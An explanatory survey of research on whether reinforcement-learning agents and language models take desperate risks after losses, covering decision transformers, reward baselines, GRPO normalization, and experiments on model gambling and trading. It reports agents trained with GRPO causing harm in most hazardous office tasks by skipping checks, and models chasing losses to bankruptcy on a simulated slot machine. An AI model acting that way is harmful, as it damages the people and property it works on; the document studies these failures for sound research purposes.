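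Lepel and Barakat varied the reference point in a simulation of Bitcoin trading and found that lower reference points gave higher prospect-theory scores. The same profit counts as a larger gain when the reference point is lower, so this result is expected and doesn't show that the agents traded differently.

Liu (2026), in *Incorporating Cognitive Biases into Reinforcement Learning for Financial Decision-Making*, built a simpler trading agent by multiplying the loss at each step by a factor of between 1 and 3. Higher factors led to worse results, and changing the factor did not make the agent consistently profitable. But prices followed a random walk, on which no strategy should make money on average. The design also couldn't test gambling for resurrection, because each step's loss counted from zero, so the agent had no accumulated loss to recover, and its value function was linear over losses.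 With a factor of 2, such an agent would refuse both bets in the example, whatever its accumulated return.

Some agents that fall behind act at random instead of gambling. Ávila Pires and colleagues trained one to maximise its average result in the best cases, so only points above a threshold count. The owner of an indebted company has the same payoff. On one grid, the safest route gave about 3 points, while the riskiest gave 2.25 on average but had a one-in-eight chance of about 4.5. When the researchers set the agent to count only its very best results, it started on the riskiest route. If the first risky square gave nothing, the agent could no longer reach its threshold, so every action scored zero and it moved at random. It finished with nothing about 3% of the time, compared with 12.5% if it had stayed on the riskiest route.

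### Policies that aim for a requested return

An agent can take long shots even without being given an objective that favours them. A decision transformer, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, learns from records of past episodes. It predicts which action usually came next, given the state and the reward collected in the rest of the episode. To use it, someone requests a high return, and the agent takes the action it predicts.

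*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the program subtracts each reward from the requested return after the agent receives it. A loss therefore increases the return still to be collected. If the user requests a total of zero and the agent falls to −95, the requested return becomes +95.

Suppose the records contain 3,000 episodes that reached −95, with 1,000 taking each of the three options. Only 50 of them went on to collect 95 points, and all 50 took the long shot, so the policy takes it too. The 950 episodes in which the long shot failed don't affect this choice, because they ended with a different return from the one requested. The policy would make the same choice if failure meant losing 50 points instead of 5, although the long shot would then lose about 43 points on average. If the program requested zero further points instead, the policy would stop.

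This policy does not always maximise its chance of success. Suppose another 1,000 episodes took an option that always gave 95 points. Of the 1,050 successful episodes, 50 would still have taken the long shot, so the policy would choose it about 5% of the time, even though the other option guarantees recovery.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) demonstrated the problem using a similar task. One action always paid 1 point, while another was a gamble that paid 1 point half the time but lost 2.5 points on average overall. In records of random play, a third of the episodes that earned exactly 1 point came from the gamble. A policy that copied those episodes would gamble a third of the time and lose 0.17 points on average. A trained decision transformer averaged −0.02 points at best, while a standard method that estimates the value of each action earned the full point.

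In a version of the puzzle game 2048, the decision transformer won at most about 60% of games, and increasing its training data from 5% to 100% of 5 million frames made no difference. Paster and colleagues prove that a policy of this kind can reliably achieve a requested result only if that result is independent of the luck in the episode. In a game without chance, moves that worked once will work again.

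The remedy was to group episodes by the agent's behavior and label each group with its average return. With accurate labels, all three options at −95 would be labeled zero, and the 50 lucky episodes would no longer look like a way to earn 95 points. This method earned the full point in the gambling task and won about 80% of its games of 2048.

In 2019, Schmidhuber had already proposed using expected returns in environments that involve chance, according to Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that the simpler method comes close to the best policy when chance plays a small enough part, but show that it can be unstable elsewhere.

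Another remedy labels each action with its worst-case return. This would favour stopping at −95, since the even bet can lose 10 points and the long shot can lose 5. Researchers developed this method for games in which a high score might only mean that the opponent played badly. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling*, a 2025 paper, points out that these labels are accurate only if the game itself involves no chance.

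Russo (2026) is more favourable to imitating success. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* proves that exact imitation of successful episodes never has a lower success rate than the policy that produced the records. This is compatible with Paster and colleagues' results, because a higher success rate can go with a lower average return. In the 3,000 episodes, attempts to reach zero succeed 1.7% of the time, and imitating the successes raises this to 5%. If a failed long shot loses 50 points, the same change lowers the average further return from about −14 to −43. Russo warns that counting every return above a threshold as a success can create this kind of conflict with the real objective.

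Developers use the same technique when they fine-tune language models on their highest-scoring answers. In Russo's description of text generation, each chosen word is added to the text, so the records contain no choices that scored well through outside luck. The records of a model that trades in a market or plays against an unpredictable opponent can contain such choices, and the model may learn to imitate them.

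## Analysis of reward baselines: when subtracting an average creates a real reference point

Three points of reward can be good or poor, depending on what the agent could have expected. Training programs therefore often subtract an average, called the baseline, from the reward and use the difference, called the advantage. The program makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a positive advantage as a better result than expected and a negative one as a worse result. This description sounds much like Kőszegi and Rabin's reference point.

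A baseline can make an agent gamble for resurrection only if it changes which policy is best and depends on a standing that the agent can observe when it acts. A baseline that doesn't change the best policy affects only how the agent learns. If the agent can't observe its standing, it can't gamble more when it is behind.

### Why an ordinary baseline drops out

Suppose a policy takes action a with probability π(a), and that action earns R(a) on average. The policy's expected reward is the sum of π(a) × R(a) over all actions. Training moves the policy in the direction that raises this sum fastest, which is the policy gradient:

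Σ ∇π(a) × R(a)

Here ∇π(a) describes how the probability of action a changes as training adjusts the policy. If the program subtracts the same baseline b from every reward, the gradient becomes:

Σ ∇π(a) × (R(a) − b) = Σ ∇π(a) × R(a) − b × Σ ∇π(a)

The action probabilities always add up to 1, so if some rise, others must fall by the same total. This makes Σ ∇π(a) zero, and the baseline drops out of the expected gradient. The proof works for any baseline that doesn't depend on the action, including one that differs from state to state.

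In practice, a program tries one action at a time and divides each advantage by the action's probability to avoid overcounting common actions. Suppose one action earns 3 points and another earns 2, and the policy picks each with probability 1/2. The table shows how strongly each trial pushes the policy towards the 3-point action.

| Baseline | Push after earning 3 | Push after earning 2 | Average push |
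|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +6 | −4 | +1 |
| 2.5 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 100 | −194 | +196 | +1 |

With a baseline of 100, both actions count as large losses, but the average update is the same. A baseline of 2.5 is better only because it removes the noise. An ordinary baseline therefore fails the first test. Programs also commonly leave out rewards the agent collected before it acted, since the action can't have affected them, so an agent that has lost 95 points learns as if it had lost nothing.

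Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, give the same proof for language models, where the action is a whole response. The baseline can be the average reward of other responses to the same prompt. Many programs include the response itself in that average. Although the baseline then depends on the response, the only effect is to shrink every advantage by the same fraction. With eight responses, each advantage is seven-eighths of what it would be if the response were left out. Han and Hu find that adding a constant to every reward can change the result in one case, when an older version of the model wrote the responses and the program caps the weights it uses to correct for this.

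### When quitting early becomes attractive

Subtracting a constant from the reward at every step can change what is best for the agent if it can influence how many steps there are. Suppose an agent does two kinds of task, each lasting ten steps unless it quits. One gives 3 points a step and the other gives 1, so the average is 2. If the program subtracts 2 from every reward, the agent loses a point on each step of the second task. It does best to quit that task at once, although staying would have earned it 10 points under the original rewards. Quitting would still be better with a 5-point penalty, because staying would lose it 10 points.

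The proof doesn't cover this case because the total subtracted is 2 points times the number of steps, which depends on what the agent does. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, give an example in which an agent loses a point on every step until it reaches a goal. The best policy is to reach the goal as fast as possible, but if the program subtracts the average reward of −1, every step is worth zero and all policies are equally good. They therefore recommend subtracting the average reward only in tasks that never end, where a constant shift doesn't change which policy is best.

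A per-step penalty passes the first test but fails the second. The penalty is the same whether the agent is 95 points ahead or behind, so the agent quits the low-reward task either way.

### Dividing by the spread

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is a popular way to train language models to reason. The model answers the same prompt several times, and the program scores each answer by taking its reward, subtracting the group's average, and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If each answer's reward depends only on that answer, subtracting the average is harmless, but dividing by the standard deviation is not.

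Suppose a group has G results, all equal except one that is worse by d points. The bad result is d(G − 1)/G below the average, and each of the others is d/G above it. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance:

√(((G − 1)²d²/G² + (G − 1)d²/G²) / G) = d√(G − 1) / G

The bad result therefore scores:

−(d(G − 1)/G) / (d√(G − 1)/G) = −√(G − 1)

The size of the loss, d, has cancelled out. In a group of eight, the bad result scores −2.65 and the others score +0.38, whether it was worse by one point or by a million. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* that a single extreme result approaches this limit even if the others are unequal, and that the differences among the others' scores then vanish. The exact limit depends on how the program calculates the standard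 deviation. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) uses a slightly different formula, which gives −2.47. Larger groups raise the limit, and *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) calculates a limit of about 1.5 for a group of 4 results and 14 for a group of 200.

Now suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 0, while a gamble gives +1 with a 99% chance and −1,000 with a 1% chance. The gamble loses about 9 points on average. The next table shows the total score of the gambles in a group of four gambles and four safe actions. Training makes gambling more likely if the average total is positive.

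| Result | Chance | Total without dividing | Total after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four gambles succeed | 96.1% | +2 | +4.0 |
| One gamble fails | 3.9% | −498.5 | −1.5 |
| Average | | −18 | +3.8 |

The averages include the tiny chance that more than one gamble fails. If the program only subtracts the average, it trains the model to avoid the gamble. If it also divides, it trains the model to gamble, even if failure lost a million points. The result has the same sign for every other mix of the two actions. In evenly split groups, training would discourage the gamble only if it failed more than about a quarter of the time.

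Once the model always gambles, training can't correct it, because a group has no safe action to compare with the failures.

The model takes this rare-ruin bet, which both a risk-neutral agent and one that follows the 1992 formula would refuse. It learns to gamble because training discards information about how bad failure is, not because it is trying to recover a loss, and it would take the same bet when it was ahead. The same training teaches the model to avoid the reverse bet, a 1% chance of winning 1,000 points and a 99% chance of losing 1, even though that bet gains about 9 points on average and a gambler desperate to recover a loss would take it.

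### What group-relative training optimises

When answers are either right or wrong, division does less harm. Without it, training maximises the average success rate, p. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that GRPO instead maximises something close to the arcsine of √p. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) derives the exact result for groups of any size and concludes that the division is the only step that changes the objective.

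The arcsine curve is steep near 0% and 100%, so raising the success rate on a question from 1% to 2% counts about four times as much as raising it from 50% to 51%. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a difficulty bias and proposes a variant without the division, Dr. GRPO. The bias affects which questions the model improves on, but a higher success rate is always better, so it never makes a wrong answer preferable to a right one. The reversal in the gambling example requires at least three different rewards.

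The division does real damage in forecasting, where many different rewards are possible. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening. Half of a group's forecasts are 80% and half are 99%, and each forecast's reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result.

| | Event happens (80%) | Event doesn't happen (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the 99% forecast, without dividing | +0.11 | −1.50 | −0.21 |
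| Score of the 99% forecast, after dividing | +1 | −1 | +0.60 |

An overconfident forecast deserves a heavy penalty when it is wrong, but its error also widens the spread of rewards in the group. Dividing by that spread shrinks the penalty to the size of the bonus for being right.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found this in practice. In a simulation with 20 categories of events, GRPO drove the forecasts to 1% or 99%, the lowest and highest probabilities allowed. The forecasts were off by an average of 24 percentage points, compared with 0.2 without the division. When they trained a language model to predict the results of gene experiments, the errors were 29 points with the division and about 4 without it. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains forecasting agents, drops the division for this reason.

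Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TAP*, studied agents that carry out office tasks with hidden hazards. An agent can act directly, which is quicker and usually safe, or check first, which slightly reduces its reward. Before GRPO training, the model Qwen3-8B caused harm in 31% of the episodes that contained a hazard on one benchmark. After training, it caused harm in 86%.

The division isn't the only cause. Acting directly also had the higher average reward in these tasks, so a program that maximised the plain average would have favoured it too. Multiplying the penalties by 4 or 8, as Dong and colleagues did, is a better test of the division. Most episodes with a hazard still ended in harm, and the agents rarely checked first, which is consistent with the limit on outlier scores.

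Their own method, TAP, gives much more weight to the worst results in each group. It cut harm on that benchmark to zero for Qwen3-8B, but only from 34% to 28% for a second model. TAP's scores are also limited, because no result in a group of eight can score below −7. With four gambles and four safe actions, TAP would still favour the gamble that loses 1,000 points 1% of the time, because most groups contain no failure. Dong and colleagues gave the agents more failures to learn from by making hazards appear in 40% of training episodes, and adjusted the weights to match the true rate.

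Dropping the division doesn't always help. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues that the division works as an adaptive step size, taking larger steps on prompts whose rewards vary little. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing it improved results when rewards were noisy, but made little difference on mathematics questions with right-or-wrong answers. In a small experiment on school mathematics, *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) found Dr. GRPO ahead by at most 1.8 percentage points, about the difference between two runs of the same method. The case against dividing is strongest when a few results are far worse than the rest.

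### KTO's reference point

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (*KTO*; Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trains language models on answers that people have marked as good or bad, using a value function based on prospect theory. It replaces prospect theory's power function with a logistic curve, which is also concave for gains and convex for losses but easier to optimise. It leaves out probability weighting, because a person who reads an answer doesn't see the probabilities of the other possible answers.

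Gains and losses in KTO measure how much more likely the model has become to give a particular answer than it was before this training, not points it has won or lost. If the model is now three times as likely to give an approved answer, the logarithm of that ratio is 1.10. The reference point is the average of the same logarithm over the model's own answers, which measures how far the model as a whole has moved. If that average is 0.30, subtracting it from 1.10 gives the approved answer a gain of 0.80. For a disapproved answer, the same difference would count as a loss.

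Generating new answers to calculate this average would be slow, so the program estimates it by pairing each prompt with the answer to a different prompt. If the estimate is negative, the program sets it to zero.

This reference point affects what the model learns. On a set of school mathematics problems, a model trained with KTO scored 53.5%. Without the reference point it scored 49.5%, and with a straight line in place of the S-shaped curve it scored 42.0%. The curve is nearly flat far from the reference point, so training largely ignores an approved answer that the model has become far less likely to give. This helps if someone approved the answer by mistake, but it can also keep the model from learning good answers that are hard to learn.

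KTO fails the second test. The reference point isn't part of the model's input when it answers, and it has nothing to do with whether the model is ahead or behind on a task. The value function is meant to describe the person who judges the answer. By default it isn't even loss averse, because it weights good and bad answers equally. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the same reference point to train code-writing models, and this gives them no incentive to take desperate risks either.

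### Rewards that depend on rank

The baseline proof also fails when one answer can change the rewards of the others. Suppose a program gives each answer in a group of two a bonus point if the answers differ. The bonus also raises the group's average by a point, so subtracting the average cancels it.

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that when an answer's reward depends on the other answers in its group, subtracting the average trains each answer to beat the others. They tested this with a reward for matching the range of opinions people gave in surveys. With two answers per question, GRPO made the model converge on the majority opinion, and its squared error rose from 0.20 to 0.49. A corrected version that credits each answer for its effect on the whole group reduced the error to 0.08.

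If an answer's reward is the share of its group that it beats, the size of a loss doesn't matter. The gamble that usually yields +1 therefore looks much better than a safe action that yields 0, because it wins 99% of comparisons. Ignoring the size of rewards can also be useful. *Follow the Winners* (2026) found that training based on ranks stayed stable when a few rewards were enormous, while GRPO did not. The model still generates each answer without access to the other answers' scores, so it has no information about whether that answer is behind.

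Suppose two agents play a game in which the agent with the higher final score earns a reward of 1 and the other earns nothing. One agent moves last and can either keep its score or take a bet with a 20% chance of gaining 15 points and an 80% chance of losing 50.

| Agent's position | Chance of winning if it keeps its score | Chance of winning if it bets |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points behind | 0% | 20% |
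| 10 points ahead | 100% | 20% |

The bet loses 37 points on average, but an agent that is behind should take it. This contest passes both tests, because rewarding rank changes which policy is best and the agent can see the score. The rival's score works as a real reference point, even for an agent that only maximises expected reward.

With more time left, an agent that is behind may have other choices. *Hail Mary Pass* (2023) models a winner-takes-all contest in which competing is costly and either side can drop out. A follower who is not far behind stays in, hoping to catch up through a risky move, but loses that hope if no such move is available.

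People don't always behave this way in contests. *Evidence gathering under competitive and noncompetitive rewards* (2024) reviews models that predict contestants will take the greatest possible risk when the winner takes everything, but participants in an experiment by Nieken did not. Taylor found that when fund managers' results were reviewed partway through a contest, the leaders took more risk and those behind took less. *Reference Points, Risk-Taking Behavior, and Competitive Outcomes in Sequential Settings* (2024) describes an experiment by Schwerter in which people took more risk after seeing that a peer had earned more, even though the experimenter had fixed the peer's earnings in advance. This is consistent with people using a peer's earnings as a reference point, which an agent trained only to maximise its own expected points would not do.

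## Experiments on language models that are losing

A language model first learns to predict text that people wrote, and some of that text is about gamblers, investors and generals who were losing. A model could therefore learn to take risks to recover a loss even if no later training rewards it. Researchers have looked for this habit by giving models the kinds of choices used in experiments on people.

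### Sure amounts and gambles

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, had nine models choose between a sure amount and a 50/50 gamble, with gains and losses of 20 pence to £12. In most cases, the models chose the option with the higher expected value. Five of them, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, took at least 94% of the gambles worth more on average than the sure amount and at most 10% of those worth less. The other four were less accurate; for example, GPT-4o mini took 54% of the gambles worth less, and Llama 4 Maverick rarely gambled.

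The models' loss-aversion factors ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, well below the 2.25 in the 1992 formula. This doesn't tell us what a losing model would do, because loss aversion cancels out when a bet can at best bring the agent back to zero. It is more useful to look at gambles that had the same average as the sure amount. An agent with a convex value curve for losses would take such a gamble whenever both options were losses, but every model except GPT-4o mini usually took the sure amount. (That result combines gains and losses, so it could hide some risk-seeking over losses alone.)

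Marks and Vollberg also asked the models to rate how good or bad single outcomes would feel. The ratings jumped for small amounts and then flattened, with exponents between 0.01 and 0.37. A model that chose according to these ratings would be extremely reckless when it was behind. Even with an exponent of 0.37, it would take an even-stakes bet to erase its loss whenever the chance of winning was above 23%, compared with 45.7% for the 1992 exponent. But the ratings did not carry over into choice. When two of the models rated many outcomes together, the curve almost disappeared, and the ratings did not reliably predict choices better than the amounts of money did.

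Training in mathematical reasoning seems to bring models' choices closer to maximizing expected value. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 people. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem before they answer, chose much as a risk-neutral agent would, for both gains and losses. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 changed their choices with the wording more than people did. They also changed their behavior a lot when the researchers replaced the stated odds with a list of past results, while the reasoning models changed theirs much less. Among versions of the same open models, those trained for mathematical reasoning behaved like the reasoning models, and the ordinary versions behaved like the conversational ones.

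*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports similar results. Qwen3 models that reasoned first showed almost no loss aversion. For several models that answered directly, the fitted formula implied that a larger possible loss made a gamble more attractive. These models probably didn't understand the task, so their answers are poor evidence of a preference for losses.

Among older models, larger and newer ones tended to be more rational about beliefs, such as forecasts, but less rational about preferences, such as attitudes to risk. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) gave models questions from classic psychology experiments. One question has two versions. In the first, a person receives $1,000 and then chooses between another $500 and an even chance of another $1,000. In the second, she receives $2,000 and then chooses between losing $500 and an even chance of losing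 $1,000. Both versions offer $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, but most people take the sure amount in the first and gamble in the second. On six questions about preferences, Claude 2 gave one humanlike answer, and the larger and newer Claude 3 Opus gave four. On ten questions about beliefs, Gemini 1.0 Pro gave two rational answers, and the newer Gemini 1.5 Pro gave ten. Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback was partly responsible for the humanlike preferences. Telling models to think like a rational investor reduced the biases only modestly.

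*Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 gambled on losses more often than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o more often than GPT-4. The increase doesn't necessarily reflect a growing taste for risk, because a risk-neutral agent would have gambled on 25% of those questions, and a model that began below that level would have become more accurate by gambling more.

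### The story around the loss

Payne (2025), in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, gave five models short stories with three options that had the same average result. Each story had one version about gains and one about losses. The table shows how often the models chose the safest option.

| Story | Gain version | Loss version |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 89% | 8% |
| Border dispute | 68% | 25% |
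| Maritime crisis | 55% | 24% |
| Business merger | 62% | 66% |
| Trade route | 82% | 88% |
| Career change | 42% | 87% |

Prospect theory predicts the first three rows but not the last, where the models became much more cautious about losses. When Payne stated the same kinds of choices in purely mathematical terms for two of the models, the difference between gains and losses disappeared.

The result in the championship story may have a simpler explanation. In the gain version, the score is tied with two minutes left, so a sure lead of half a point could win the title. In the loss version, the team is 15 points behind, and keeping the deficit half a point smaller is useless. The riskiest option couldn't close the gap either, but a coach who cares only about winning has no reason to play safe. The models may have been repeating ordinary sports advice for a team in that position.

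The championship story affected the reasoning model o3 about as strongly as the others. This seems to conflict with the results of Ge and colleagues, but their experiments described gambles as plain amounts and odds. Reasoning may remove the effect of the word "lose" without removing the effect of a familiar story. Payne found little connection between how often a model calculated expected values and how much the story affected its choice.

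Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, tested models that answered without reasoning first. In one scenario, a disease threatens 600 people, and the model can save 200 for certain or take a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. The loss version describes the same options in terms of deaths: 400 people die for certain, or there is a one-in-three chance that nobody dies. Across four scenarios, the models chose the safe option less often in the loss version. The drop ranged from 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79 for Llama 4 Maverick.

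The models could then read up to four cards with more information about the options. GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 4, while GPT-4o mini's rose from 60 to 66. Most cards gave reasons to avoid the risky option, so GPT-4.1 may simply have found a better argument for avoiding it.

Students who had read at most one card showed a gap of only 19 points. That comparison is rough, because the students saw gains and losses in different scenarios. But if the models' gaps really are larger than people's, one possible reason is that the disease problem is famous, and a model can learn the textbook answer from accounts of the original experiment.

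### Losses that someone has already paid

The models in these experiments chose between possible losses but had not yet lost anything. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) instead gave models stories about a gambler's earlier results. In some stories the gambler had already settled those results, and in others they were still unsettled. The model then chose a wager of 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs for the next session.

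Models wagered more after large settled losses than after small ones. This comparison does not directly measure the effect of settling a loss of a given size. Imas had found that people bet less after paying a loss. Casino customers also took less risk on the visit after a large loss. The models also wagered more after large paper losses, which were still unsettled, but less after small ones.

Walsh and Barkett then studied the activations of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. Activations are the long lists of numbers a model produces as it reads a prompt. Using 756 pairs of prompts, they subtracted the average activations for unsettled results from the average for settled ones. They could also use this difference to tell the two apart in new prompts. When they added it while the model was choosing a wager, the median change in the wager was zero at every strength they tried. The average wager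 rose slightly whether they pushed the model towards "settled" or "unsettled".

The model's bets may still be related to whether a loss is settled. When Walsh and Barkett asked Gemma to classify each story, a similar push raised the share of "settled" answers only from 14% to 20%. A push that barely changes how the model classifies a loss is unlikely to change how it reacts to one.

### A slot machine with free stakes

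In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had six models play a simulated slot machine: OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 2 9B, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Meta's LLaMA 3.1 8B. Each game began with $100 and ended when the model stopped or went bankrupt. The machine had a 30% chance of paying three times the stake, so every bet lost 10% of the stake on average, and a risk-neutral player who knew the odds would have stopped at once.

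The 1992 formula predicts that an agent will refuse to stake $10 on this machine at the start of the game but will accept the same bet once it is $20 down, because a win would then bring it back to exactly zero.

In half of the games the stake was always $10, and in the other half the model chose a stake between $5 and $100 every round. Lee and colleagues tested both rules with 32 different prompts, and each model played 50 games for every combination of rule and prompt, for a total of 19,200 games across all models. Half of the prompts left out information about the chance of winning, so the models didn't always know how bad the bet was.

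With fixed stakes, each model went bankrupt in 0% to 3.1% of its games. With free stakes, each went bankrupt in 5% to 72%. LLaMA had the largest increase, from 0.4% to 72.3%.

Models that chose their own stakes could also bet more, which could explain the difference. For three of the models, Lee and colleagues therefore compared a fixed stake with a free choice up to the same maximum. Free choice still raised the bankruptcy rate by 7 to 45 percentage points, depending on the maximum. GPT-4o mini went bankrupt more often with free choice even though it staked less each time. When it could bet up to $70, it bet only $15 to $20 on average but kept playing for 17 to 20 rounds.

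The researchers then gave LLaMA one extra freedom at a time:

| Rule for the stake | Games ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| Always $70 | 2% |
| Model chooses once, up to $70 | 5% |
| Model chooses every round, up to $70 | 85% |
| Model chooses every round, up to $100 | 80% |

LLaMA usually stopped after its first loss when its stake was fixed, but played for about 16 rounds when it could change the stake. Someone who made 16 bets of $10 would go bankrupt only about 12% of the time, so LLaMA must also have been staking much more than $10 a round.

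Some of the jump may come from the rules of the game. Under the first rule, a model that has lost $70 of its $100 can't afford another $70 bet, so it has little chance to chase its losses. The second rule gives a fairer comparison, because the model could have picked a small stake and continued. In another run, letting the models revise their stakes raised the bankruptcy rate from 6% to 82% for LLaMA and from 1% to 15% for Gemma. With fixed stakes, however, LLaMA bet in only 56 of 100 games and Gemma in only 21, so some of the gap came from whether the models played at all.

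Lee and colleagues also measured loss chasing by the share of its balance that a model staked. After one loss, this share rose by 58% with free stakes and by 10% with fixed ones. The share can rise without any decision to bet more. A player who stakes $37 of her $100, loses, and stakes $37 again has raised the share by 59%. The measure also counts every fall in the share as zero, so a player who varied her stakes at random would seem to be chasing losses. The bankruptcy rates don't have this problem.

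The share of their balance that the models bet also rose by 28% after a win, even though an unchanged stake would have been a smaller share of the new balance. Being behind was therefore not the only thing that made the models bet more boldly.

### Targets that the models set for themselves

In a second game, the models could leave with their money or choose among three gambles that all lost money on average. About 19% of games ended in bankruptcy. When the prompt asked the model to set its own target, the rate rose to 36%. The models also chose the riskiest gamble 38% to 42% of the time instead of 26% to 32%, although it lost as much on average as the least risky one.

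A target above the model's balance could act as a reference point, which would put the model in the loss domain before it had lost anything. It could also give the model a reason for bold play, like the debtor who must reach an exact sum. Both explanations work best if the target stays fixed, but the models often raised theirs, so a model could win repeatedly and still be behind. Counting only explicitly stated targets, models raised them in 25% to 37% of games with the goal prompt and almost never without it.

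An instruction to maximise the final balance left the bankruptcy rate at about 19% in this game. On the slot machine, an explicit instruction to maximise expected value narrowed the gap between free and fixed stakes in every model that showed a gap. Some models could apparently make better decisions, but did so only when the prompt pointed them to the right calculation.

Lee and colleagues also changed the bets of the two open models, LLaMA and Gemma, by altering their internal activations. They computed the difference between activations from rounds with unusually bold bets and rounds with unusually cautious ones, and adding this difference made both models stake a larger share of their balance. But they had first removed the effect of the balance, so the difference reflects boldness in general and does not show that the models were reacting to being behind.

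All six models are small, and by late 2026 they were also old. GPT-5.2 seldom took the worse gamble in Marks and Vollberg's experiment, so it might do much better on the slot machine. Single choices can't confirm this, because GPT-4o mini got into trouble on the slot machine by making many moderate bets in a row.

### Trading in simulated markets

In *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models*, Hashimoto, Takayanagi and colleagues (2025) told models that they had bought ten shares at 300 each and had 30,000 left in cash. When the price had risen to a new high, GPT-4o sold in 97 of 100 trials. When it had fallen to a new low, GPT-4o bought more in 90 trials, Qwen 2.5 7B in 93 and Llama 3.1 8B in 74.

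These models spent safe cash on more of a share that had lost them money, which goes further than the disposition effect, where investors just keep such a share. Earlier prices also affected their choices. GPT-4o bought more in 15 trials when the share had fallen from a peak but was still above its purchase price, compared with 3 when the price was at its peak.

But the researchers asked the models for an order every time, so the models had little opportunity to do nothing. They also told the models to behave as an investor and explain their emotions. A model that was only following the advice to buy low and sell high would have made the same trades. To rule this out, the researchers would need to show the same prices to a model that had never owned the share.

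Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, built a market in which agents running on 14 different models traded a share with a constant true value of 14. The agents were more likely to sell when the price was above what they had paid, even after the researchers controlled for the agents' own price forecasts. However, the researchers treated the agents' starting shares as having cost 14, so until an agent bought more, a gain meant that the share was overpriced and selling was the sensible choice. Controlling for forecasts may not have fully removed this effect.

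Prompts can also create these habits. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents*, gave half of their simulated investors a loss-averse personality. With all four models tested, these investors were more likely to stay with a trading style after it had done badly. The experiment shows that a model can follow a description of a loss-averse investor, but not what it would do without one.

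### Agents with trading accounts

Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, recorded the trades of two groups of agents between February and August 2026. The second group traded with leverage at live prices, mostly with pretend money. If these agents were gambling to recover losses, they should have increased their leverage after losing. Their leverage instead depended mainly on the risk setting the user had chosen. Nothing else the researchers measured, including recent profits and losses, had a comparable effect.

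The trading system automatically closed 205 of the second group's 6,400 positions because losses had used up the money behind them. These 205 positions accounted for 74% of all losses. Agents set to follow price trends and trade as often as possible held 62% of them, but only about 11% of all positions, so these settings may explain much of what could look like desperate gambling.

The agents also behaved differently from the human currency traders, who moved their loss limits further away and closed winning positions early. Barton and colleagues found no case of an agent abandoning its plan in 131 trades with exit limits set in advance. Agents without such limits often held winning positions for too long. Almost half of all positions that had been at least 3% ahead within a day ended at a loss.

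Most of these agents ran on one model, Qwen3.7-Plus. The researchers also replayed 416 market situations with three frontier models, including Claude Fable 5, and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions. They scored individual trades, so the test does not show whether any of the models takes more risk after losing.

Two smaller studies also show no sign of models raising their bets after losses. In *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026), all four agents closed losing positions faster than winning ones. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), six models traded through the falling American stock market of 2022, and all lost less than the market index because they held less stock. They may have been cautious from the start, so this result doesn't show that losses made them more careful.

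*The Energy Society* (2026) comes closer to testing a survival threshold. Its agents choose jobs of different difficulty and shut down if they run out of energy. When the researchers halved the number of jobs, the larger models stayed active for fewer rounds, but the three small ones survived throughout. The models did not generally shift to harder jobs. But making jobs scarce does not put every agent close to shutdown, so a stronger test would compare the same agent's choices when it has plenty of energy and when it has almost none.

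### Imitation, arithmetic or preference

Suppose two copies of a model each have $60 and can bet $40 at even money with a 47% chance of winning. One started with $100 and the other with $60. Under the 1992 value curve, the first copy should bet and the second should refuse. If both copies bet but change their minds once they work out that the bet loses $2.40 on average, the cause is poor arithmetic. If only the first copy bets, and only when the prompt reads like a casino story, the model is probably imitating gamblers. A stable preference about losses should persist after the model does the calculation and when the story changes.

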